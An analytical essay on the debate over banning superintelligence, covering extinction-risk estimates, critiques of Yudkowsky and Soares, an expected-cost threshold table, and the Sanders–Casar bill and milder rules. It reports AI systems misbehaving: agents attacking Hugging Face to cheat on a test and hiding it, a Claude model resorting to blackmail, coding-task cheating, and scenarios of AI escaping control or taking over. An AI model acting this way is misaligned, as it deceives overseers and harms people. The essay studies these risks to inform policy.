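Some supporters of the warnings have overstated this. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Emma Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her participants could worry about as many risks as they liked, but a legislator with one afternoon for AI, or a foundation with one grant, has to choose among them.

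*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same criticism. It describes the experiments as evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open how the warnings affect funding, regulators and political agendas. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments since the incidents of 2026.

Phillips writes that the British government's AI Security Institute has moved from evaluating ethical concerns to evaluating cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. He offers this as a sign that serious people take the danger seriously. A critic could reply that a public body with limited staff has stopped examining the harms that Bender worries about. One institute doesn't establish a pattern, and other regulators may have taken over the work, but this kind of evidence could settle whether extinction warnings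 are a distraction.

The wording of a warning probably matters too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds distraction plausible when a warning is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet, and openly plays down present harm. Elon Musk came close to that when he said that climate change is bad but "it's not going to kill everyone", a remark Seymour quotes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. By contrast, the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* lists lost jobs and liberties before extinction.

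### Who counts as an expert

The distraction charge is perhaps most convincing when it concerns the press, because an interview programme has room for only a few guests. Prospect lamented how little journalists asked about the basis for Coxon's and Hubinger's claims. The journalists seemed to assume that the people who make the technology must know best. Bender told the magazine that reporters are too credulous of industry insiders, whether those insiders love AI or fear it, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that rules based on "a future fantasy" will miss where power really lies.

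Surveys of a wider group of experts find a wider range of fears. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists from several countries which three of 24 areas of AI risk concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). "Dangerous capabilities" drew 21.6%. Each area would have received 12.5% if everyone had chosen at random, so the experts had preferences but were far from a consensus. Some who fear superintelligence in the 2030s may have chosen other areas because the question covered only the years to 2030.

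Excluding the builders would also be a mistake. OpenAI's staff know things about how its agents behave that no linguist can learn from published papers, and employees are often the only people who can reveal what a company has kept quiet. But that doesn't mean they know what a system will do to a society in ten years. Big Technology calls the percentages guesswork that sounds like mathematics. Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* calls for far more pluralism in the debate, because nobody, including AI's creators, seems able to make useful predictions about AI.

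If nobody can forecast the technology, sceptics like Seymour can't be sure that the risk is nonsense either. Calling AI a con also doesn't remove the need to study what it does. Blix and Glimmer, who write from the left, call the language of scams and bubbles "dangerously inadequate" in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, at a time when AI tools are getting people's visas revoked.

A producer examining Hubinger's 10% estimate could have invited guests with different expertise. Hubinger could explain why he doubts that his company can control its future models. A virologist could explain how hard it would be for such a model to make a weapon. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has already warned about the risk AI poses to banking systems, and he knows far more than either of them about what would happen if payments stopped.

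## Is the case for danger too weak to justify a ban?

Critics are right that nobody has shown that superintelligence would kill everyone, but a ban doesn't require that much certainty. On fairly ordinary assumptions, a risk of a few per cent could justify a ban that worked.

Some people who doubt the extinction warning have still supported a pause in AI development. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), an AFP report, notes that Gary Marcus signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause but not the later one-sentence statement on extinction. He asked why anyone who really believed in an existential risk would be working on AI.

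### Where do the percentages come from?

Estimates of the extinction risk vary widely. Evan Hubinger puts it above 10% within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 10–20%, according to Common Dreams. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, puts it at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). A large survey of AI researchers found a median of 5–10%, depending on the wording of the question, and a mean of 15–20%, according to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026).

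Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore all such probabilities. They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records on other subjects. A post on Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, compares AI company staff trading such numbers to students arguing late at night in a dormitory.

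These figures can't be based on counts of past extinctions in the way that a medicine's side-effect rates are based on counts of past cases. If a leaflet gives a one in 1,000 chance of a rash, somebody gave the tablets to thousands of patients and counted the rashes. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk, but only for today's technology. Scientists can estimate the danger from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate, but they have no equivalent theory for AI.

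Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly he believes something. It means he finds extinction at least as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. We can check whether his beliefs are consistent, and they wouldn't be if he also put the risk over the next 50 years at 5%. If he made hundreds of forecasts about ordinary events, we could also check whether about one in ten of the events he called 10% likely happened. But his figure isn't a record of how often anything has happened, and an equally well-informed person can hold a very different one.

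A forecaster's good record on ordinary events wouldn't be much evidence that their extinction forecasts are accurate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overstates any smaller risk. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to establish which forecaster was better using a standard scoring method. Their example makes the problem look worse than it has to be. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, a rough calculation suggests that about a thousand would be enough, though there aren't a thousand events like the arrival of superintelligence to test them on.

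The estimates also depend on subjects AI engineers may know little about. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus complains that the people who predict extinction imagine a war between humans and machines without knowing how wars work.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a belief, namely that the risk is low enough to accept. Governments spend heavily on preventing nuclear war even though nobody can calculate its probability. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* agrees that no empirical method can produce such a probability for AI, but argues that people who reject the prediction can still take precautions.

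### Can the theory fail a test?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of writing a book about AI that avoids evidence. The three critics founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an obvious interest in whether AI is banned. They open by saying that people accuse them of destroying the world with their work.

The book predicts that present training methods will give AI systems preferences alien to ours. It compares training to evolution, from which nobody could have predicted that humans would enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this is a poor comparison, because evolution can alter only an animal's genes, which don't store what the animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every number in the network. They think training is closer to upbringing, since a child raised where everybody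 considers lending money at interest immoral will predictably think so too. Upbringing is less reassuring than they suggest, though, because plenty of people raised to think stealing is wrong still steal when they are sure nobody will catch them.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix, including a Claude model resorting to blackmail, another cheating on coding tasks, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots driving users to delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and looks human rather than alien; Hitler, for example, was a person. One reader answered that this isn't reassuring, because a selfish human who became superintelligent could also cause a disaster.

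Millions of people have friendly conversations with AI every day, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't refute their book. Companies train chatbots over and over to sound friendly, they say, so the friendliness is "just not very much evidence" about what is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues reply that by the same reasoning, you could suspect a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. The comparison is a little unfair, because we know a great deal about people who bake for their colleagues, and nobody trained this colleague over and over to seem friendly.

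Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to seem manageable while it is weak and to become lethal once it is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues expect engineers to keep it manageable throughout. Polite chatbots can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect weak AI to seem manageable.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI becomes able to overpower us, and that those ideas must work on the first try afterwards. Barnett and colleagues don't believe there is a sharp line between the two stages. They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which engineers can find and correct faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to raising unfriendly dragons, whose slow growth would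 make little difference if the adults all decided to kill you.

Some observations short of extinction should change minds. Barnett and colleagues should worry if serious failures become more common as systems improve, despite corrections, or if models learn to behave well only when they detect a test. Yudkowsky and Soares should lose confidence if researchers learn to read a system's goals and find the ones they tried to put there. They should also lose some confidence if capable agents with real power and little supervision keep following instructions year after year.

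The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face complicates both sides' arguments. OpenAI's agents attacked real companies to cheat on a test, after years of the corrections that Barnett and colleagues cite as proof that this approach works. But Barnett and colleagues had also named this sort of cheating as a plausible risk, and everyone survived and could learn from it, as they expect to happen in the middle stage.

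The summer's events changed the mind of at least one doubter. *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) is by a writer who had become more sceptical about AI after using GPT-4. The essay cites AI's solutions to famous problems in mathematics, at least 20 acts by rogue AIs that the writer considers felonies, and companies training models whose "thinking" people can't read. The mathematics shows that AI has become more capable, while the other two concern whether anyone can control it. A year earlier, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had complained about readers who adopted the pair's calmer view because GPT-5 disappointed them. They asked how reliable those readers' earlier evidence had been if one product could change their minds. The same question could be put to anyone who changes their mind because of a single break-in.

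If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the decisive test of their theory would kill the people who ran it. A theory that is very hard to check can still be true, but its supporters shouldn't be nearly certain of it.

### Will there be time?

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will change the world slowly enough for people to stay in charge. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. In O'Reilly's *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*, Narayanan describes four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people work out how to use them, and industries and laws adapt. Early factory owners gained little from electricity until they realised that it could power many small machines instead of one central engine. Narayanan and Kapoor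 expect AI's big effects to take decades for similar reasons.

*AI as Normal Technology* presents its forecast as the median outcome, which limits its use as an argument against a ban. Campaigners want a ban because of the worst outcomes. Someone could agree that AI will probably spread like electricity and still think there is a one in ten chance that it won't.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against an AI that escapes. A hospital may need years to reorganise around a new tool, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anyone to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 reply to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They write that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. They are discussing people who misuse AI,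 but the point applies equally to an AI acting on its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and recover from them. Programmers have for years had automatic tools that find security flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders could use them more effectively because they had better access to their own systems. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They doubt that restricting AI itself would achieve much. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. Yudkowsky and Soares assume in their draft treaty that large stocks of advanced chips could be controlled as uranium is.

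Resilience is a sensible defence against a criminal using a chatbot, but less obviously one against superintelligence, which by definition would outperform the defenders at nearly everything. Narayanan and Kapoor don't plan for superintelligence because they think the idea, as people usually describe it, is incoherent. Readers who agree have little reason to want a ban, but the essay won't fully reassure those who disagree.

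They seem not to have changed their forecast much in 2026. In August they published an essay, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", based on two case studies, which they list in *At a glance*. This matters because an AI that could do such research might improve itself quickly. In a Persuasion interview that year, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats among "valid things to worry about" but still expected AI's effects to unfold over decades.

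Others think the "yet" in that title may not last long. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that coming models could automate AI research, Common Dreams reported in late 2026. Around the same time, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but added "We also might not." The writer Sebastian Mallaby, in an interview excerpted in *FP! Week In Review #41* (2026), says the technology is advancing extremely fast while businesses adopt it slowly. If he is right, a laboratory could have a dangerous system while the rest of the economy still looks normal.

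### Does everyone have to die?

Some of the book's critics share its concern but not its certainty. Marcus praises it as a call to take AI risk seriously but finds its account of how AI would wipe us out weak. He argues that even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over and couldn't be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how that leads to the death of every human being, and he has never seen anyone do it well.

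A common reply is that you can predict that a chess champion will beat you without predicting her moves. That is a good reason not to demand a detailed account of how AI would cause extinction. But winning at chess only requires trapping one king, whereas extinction would require killing people on every island and in every submarine, so a superintelligence might defeat humanity and still leave many people alive.

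Another reviewer, a blogger, put the chance of extinction from an AI with the wrong goals at 2.6%. The blogger called that level of risk insane and agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that the situation was dire.

The book's conclusion requires four steps after somebody builds a superintelligence: its goals conflict with ours, it escapes control, it endangers human life, and it kills everyone. If each step has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%. To reach 95%, each step needs a probability of almost 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an AI clever enough to escape would almost certainly be clever enough to kill everyone. That is reasonable if the first AI to escape is vastly more capable than we are, but Barnett and colleagues expect weaker ones to come first.

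Talking Points Memo calls extinction "a very real risk" but a very unhelpful way to think about AI. The post suggests instead picturing a rogue system that seizes the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid and locks everyone out. People can at least imagine that and ask whether they are building something faster than they can learn to control it.

### How high would the risk have to be?

A simple expected-cost calculation shows how much certainty a ban needs. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if governments don't ban it, and *r* the share of that danger that a ban would remove for good. *L* is the number of people who would die, about 8 billion. *B* is the number of lives that a safe superintelligence would have saved during the ban. The ban saves more lives than it costs if

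*p* × *r* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *rL*).

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose the ban lasts 20 years and a safe superintelligence would have prevented either a tenth or half of those deaths. The table shows how high *p* would have to be.

| Share of the danger that the ban removes | AI would have saved 6 million lives a year | AI would have saved 30 million lives a year |
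|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 13% |
| 10% | 13% | 43% |

These figures are illustrations, but they show that the argument over certainty matters less than it seems. Hubinger's estimate would justify a reasonably effective ban unless the benefits of superintelligence were enormous. The median forecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament, 0.38%, would not justify any ban in the table. The result also depends heavily on whether the ban works, and many people doubt that China would obey one. A ban that only postponed the danger would have an *r* of zero.

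Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that AI might protect us from other disasters, for example by producing a vaccine against a new virus or helping to deal with an asteroid. The table leaves out this benefit. If the world faces a 1% chance of extinction from such causes over the 20 years, and a safe superintelligence would remove it, then a ban leads to 80 million more expected deaths, which raises the 2.9% in the table to 4.8%. Miotti would answer that his ban leaves other AI free to do this work. Yudkowsky and Soares would find that harder to claim, because their ban is much broader.

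The case for a ban also depends on how much milder rules would achieve. If mandatory standards would remove 40% of the danger at little cost and a ban would remove 50%, only the extra 10 percentage points count in favour of the ban. The threshold is then at least 13%, so a voter who takes the danger seriously can still sensibly prefer standards.

The calculation counts only people alive today and ignores the downsides of enforcing a ban, which could include war. Adding all future generations would make *L* so large that a tiny risk would justify almost any prohibition, which many people would take as a sign that the method is flawed. But to use the table, a legislator only has to decide whether the risk is above or below a rough threshold. That still takes judgement, but it is easier than defending an exact figure such as 10%.

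### Why people disagreed in 2023

Ordinary people who reject the warning mostly give different reasons from experts who reject it. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI, and why. About 31%, or roughly 340 people, disagreed. The researchers sorted the written answers of those who disagreed by theme, and some answers fitted more than one.

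| Reason for disagreeing, 2023 | Share of those who disagreed | Similar argument from a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Emily Bender: the warnings draw attention away from present harms |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | Marcus: nobody has shown how it would |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | Narayanan and Kapoor: its big effects will take decades |
| People will control AI | 9% | Barnett and colleagues: engineers can correct faults as they appear |
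| AI brings benefits | 9% | Persuasion: it may protect us from other disasters |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% | Richard Seymour: a language model has no goals of its own |

The respondents' arguments often bear only a slight resemblance to the critics'. Many respondents thought it was enough that AI wasn't dangerous in 2023, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect that we will have time to prepare. Many who trusted in human control believed that an AI can do only what people tell it. Barnett and colleagues never claimed that, and it is hard to believe after the Hugging Face attack.

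Some people still believe that AI isn't capable. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* (2026) argues that AI can't decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind. But The Indian Express points out that a system wouldn't need to be conscious or want to hurt us to be dangerous. Wide access and a badly limited objective might be enough.

None of the themes in the study concerned the basis of the probabilities or whether the theory could be tested, although those objections dominate the experts' debate. The most common answer, given by 43% of the younger half of those who disagreed and 28% of the older half, was about priorities, and climate change came up often. The sentence may have prompted this response by ranking AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People aren't always aware of their real reasons, so some may have disliked the sentence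 first and explained why afterwards.

Someone who says other problems matter more may accept everything Yudkowsky says about the danger. Answering Marcus or Barnett wouldn't change her mind. A campaigner would have to convince her that AI deserves attention ahead of the climate, or whatever other problem she has in mind.

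## Do calls for a ban help or harm milder regulation?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether demanding a ban on superintelligence makes milder AI rules easier or harder to pass. Research on protest suggests that one group's extreme tactics can win support for a more moderate group, but the evidence that extreme demands do the same is much weaker.

The strongest proposal to reach Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. The Act would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules for it, so it also contains a good deal of milder regulation, which would begin once the pause ended.

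### What the Act would prohibit

Under the Act, a system would count as superintelligence if it met either of two tests. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the first as beating human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second is being able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors narrowed the first test within three weeks. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied it to AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A chatbot that writes, translates and programs about as well as a competent person arguably met that test already. The 23 September release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to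 Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. This wording is less likely to cover existing products, but the release doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best specialist in each field. An AI could outperform the average adult years before it outperforms the specialists.

The second test is hard to apply in time, because nobody can safely wait until a system is shown to be able to destroy humanity. The Act therefore also covers warning signs. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

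A regulator can test for these capacities before a disaster, but including them makes the ban much wider. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating. If that counts as a capacity to deceive humans, the Act could cover systems that hardly anyone would call superintelligent.

The pause would start at once and cover any system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. It would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would depend heavily on the president, who could end it quickly by filling the department with officials who wrote weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

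After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the department could also order a company to modify a dangerous system, disable it or disconnect it from the internet.

Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose intellectual property and other assets, and might face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as forcing a company to dissolve permanently.

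### Models above the threshold

The pause would apply to models of a size that companies have been building since 2023. For many models, outsiders can estimate the number of training operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

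The table uses that formula for Llama and DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's published figure for GPT-3, and estimates by the research group Epoch AI for GPT-4 and Grok 3. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so the calculation counts only those. The last column uses the higher threshold in S. 2938, a milder Senate bill.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Above 10<sup>25</sup> (the Act's pause) | Above 10<sup>26</sup> (S. 2938) |
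|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | No | No |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | About 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes |

By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Leading companies rarely publish this figure for their newest models, so outsiders have to guess it.

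Exceeding the Act's limit wouldn't automatically make an existing chatbot illegal, according to Tom's Guide, but a company couldn't develop another model of that size during the pause. The Act is still looser than the treaty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares drafted, which sets a limit ten times lower.

A fixed limit on training compute will become less effective as methods improve, because developers will be able to build more capable models without exceeding it. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, beat the original GPT-4 on many tests with about a sixth of the training operations. A regulator would therefore have to keep lowering the limit or rely on testing what models can do.

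### The milder measures

S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require tests of advanced AI without banning it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in 2025. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require the Energy Secretary to set up an evaluation programme. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the programme would start within 90 days, Congress would get a plan for a permanent system within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. One of the dangers the bill lists is "scheming behavior", such as deceiving human operators or hiding capabilities. The programme would test for deception, which may be grounds for a ban under the Sanders–Casar Act.

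Some states have already passed AI laws. New York's RAISE Act requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and Illinois has passed a law on audits.

The industry has made proposals too. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set out three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Later that month, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

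| Measure | What it involves | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban, a pause and then federal licensing | Bill in committee |
| S. 2938 | Federal tests of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Bill in committee |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety plans and incident reports | State law, in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Audits of AI developers | State law |
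| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company | Voluntary |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Government support for tools to pace AI development deliberately | Employees' request |
| Amodei's three steps | Outside evaluators inside companies, coordination between companies on pace, and global cooperation | Voluntary; Anthropic has committed to the first, and OpenAI promised to match it |

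None of the other measures would prohibit superintelligence, and the accord depends on companies keeping promises that cost them money. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, lists earlier promises of this kind. Meta said it would "stop development" of systems it couldn't operate safely, OpenAI said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models outran its safeguards. The release claims that none of the companies took meaningful steps to honour its promise, which overlooks OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training that August. But in February Semafor had reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Companies couldn't drop a law in this way, because only a legislature or a court can remove one.

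### How one demand might affect another

A movement's most demanding members can change how people see its moderate members, for better or worse. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect.

Suppose Denise, the pharmacy manager in Ohio, hears that Sanders wants to imprison executives who build forbidden AI. A week later, her state senator proposes a law requiring AI companies to hire outside auditors. She may think audits are the least the companies could do, and support the law more readily than if she had never heard of the Sanders bill. Or she may suspect that audits are the first step towards shutting down the prescription software she uses, and oppose a law she would otherwise have supported.

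Legislators could react in similar ways. Once a senator has proposed a ban, a colleague can propose audits without seeming extreme. Companies may also accept audits, hoping to avoid stricter rules. Axios concluded that even if the bill failed, it showed that Sanders believed there was an audience for much more aggressive policy.

But a ban also gives opponents an easy target. Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'* calls the campaign for a moratorium a "Trojan Horse for Political Censorship" with authoritarian aims. It attacks a separate bill on data centres, by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but readers could easily become suspicious of any AI rule that Sanders supports. Republicans who dislike him might even become wary of S. 2938, which a Republican helped to write.

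Calls for a ban can also divide allies. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously. But he didn't endorse their bill, because he thinks the problem needs "a more measured approach".

The events of September 2026 are consistent with the view that calls for a ban help milder regulation, but they don't establish it. Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered faster implementation of a California law on independent oversight, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. The White House accord came six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. The proposed ban may have made these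 steps seem moderate, but the House members cited the escapes of AI agents, not the Sanders bill, and those escapes could have prompted everyone involved, including Sanders.

### Experiments on protest

The most relevant experiments are two that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022, with 2,772 participants in total. One was about the animal rights movement and the other about the climate movement. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of a second group in the same movement varied. Participants supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with it more.

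In the experiments, the effect came from the other group's radical tactics, not from a radical agenda. The Sanders–Casar Act combines a radical agenda with the ordinary tactic of introducing a bill, which suggests that it won't make audits more popular merely by going further.

A 2024 study tested the idea on a real protest. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week. Researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Within about two weeks, increased awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with stronger support for and identification with Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group.

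This study is more realistic than an experiment with invented groups, but its evidence of cause is weaker because the researchers couldn't control who heard about the protest. A United Nations climate summit was also under way that month, and following it closely might have made people both more aware of Just Stop Oil and warmer towards Friends of the Earth.

Other experiments gave less consistent results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read a fake newspaper article about a protest movement. In Britain, 485 people read about opposition to a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and in the United States, 455 read about opposition to fracking. Adding a radical group increased support for the moderates in the British experiment. In the American one, the main result was a fall in support for the radicals. Americans who sympathised with the cause reacted more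 strongly to the choice of tactics, so a radical group may mostly affect people who already support its cause.

Extreme protest can also damage a whole cause. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Trump. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people identified less with a cause after seeing protest that was highly disruptive or harmful to others.

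These findings can all be true if an extreme group loses support for itself and its cause while a rival group gains by comparison. But the rival gains only if the public can tell the two groups apart. Many British people know that Friends of the Earth didn't block the motorway, but Denise has probably never heard of ControlAI or the Center for AI Safety and would struggle to say which one wants a ban. The Future of Life Institute makes this even harder, because it both organised the statement calling for a prohibition and paid for the gentle advertisements about farmers and carpenters.

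### A blocked road and a bill

The benefits and backlash found in the protest studies may not apply to calls for a ban, because disruptive tactics and demanding policies annoy people for different reasons. A driver stuck behind a protest on the M25 loses an hour whatever she thinks of oil. The Sanders–Casar Act inconveniences nobody unless it passes, and people who dislike it can oppose it.

A closer match would be Stop AI, a small American group whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Some proposals for enforcing a ban might also affect people as extreme tactics do. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a treaty might have to be backed by military force, and readers may react to the idea of air strikes more as they would to violent protest than to strict regulation. The experiments didn't test this, so it is only a guess.

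The studies also measured support for groups and causes, not for the rules a legislature would vote on. When polled on AI rules, voters who had to choose between mandatory standards and a ban mostly chose standards, but that doesn't show that mentioning the ban made standards more attractive.

Researchers could test this with a fairly cheap survey. They could randomly assign 3,000 people to three equal groups, which would read about the Sanders–Casar Act, a blockade at OpenAI, or something unrelated. Everyone would then say whether they supported compulsory audits. If proposing a ban makes audits look moderate, the first group should support them more than the third. The second group's answers would show whether tactics matter more than demands, as they did in the 2022 experiments.

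Until someone runs that survey, the most reasonable guess is that calling for a ban barely changes public support for milder rules. It probably affects regulation more through politicians, companies and campaigners, who know how the proposals differ and bargain over them.

### All or nothing, or one step at a time

Campaigners who want only a ban, such as Yudkowsky, fear that an audit before release would come too late. A legislator who had voted for audits might also think the problem was solved and stop working on it.

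ControlAI, the group that sponsored the SciShow episode, also asks for a ban, though a narrower one than Yudkowsky's. It drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

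Other supporters of a ban would approach it in steps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for instance, suggests starting with limited transparency between the United States and China. People who take an all-or-nothing position tend to miss that a government can't enforce a limit on training if it doesn't know who is training what. Inspectors and compulsory reports would therefore be useful even to someone who considers them inadequate on their own. A stricter regulator could also later use the experience in testing models that the Energy Department would gain under S. 2938.

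A third camp thinks well-chosen steps could be enough. Amodei wants to pace the development of frontier AI, while his company continues to build more capable models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict AI. People in this camp think a ban would give up medicines and other benefits to prevent something that good regulation might prevent anyway.

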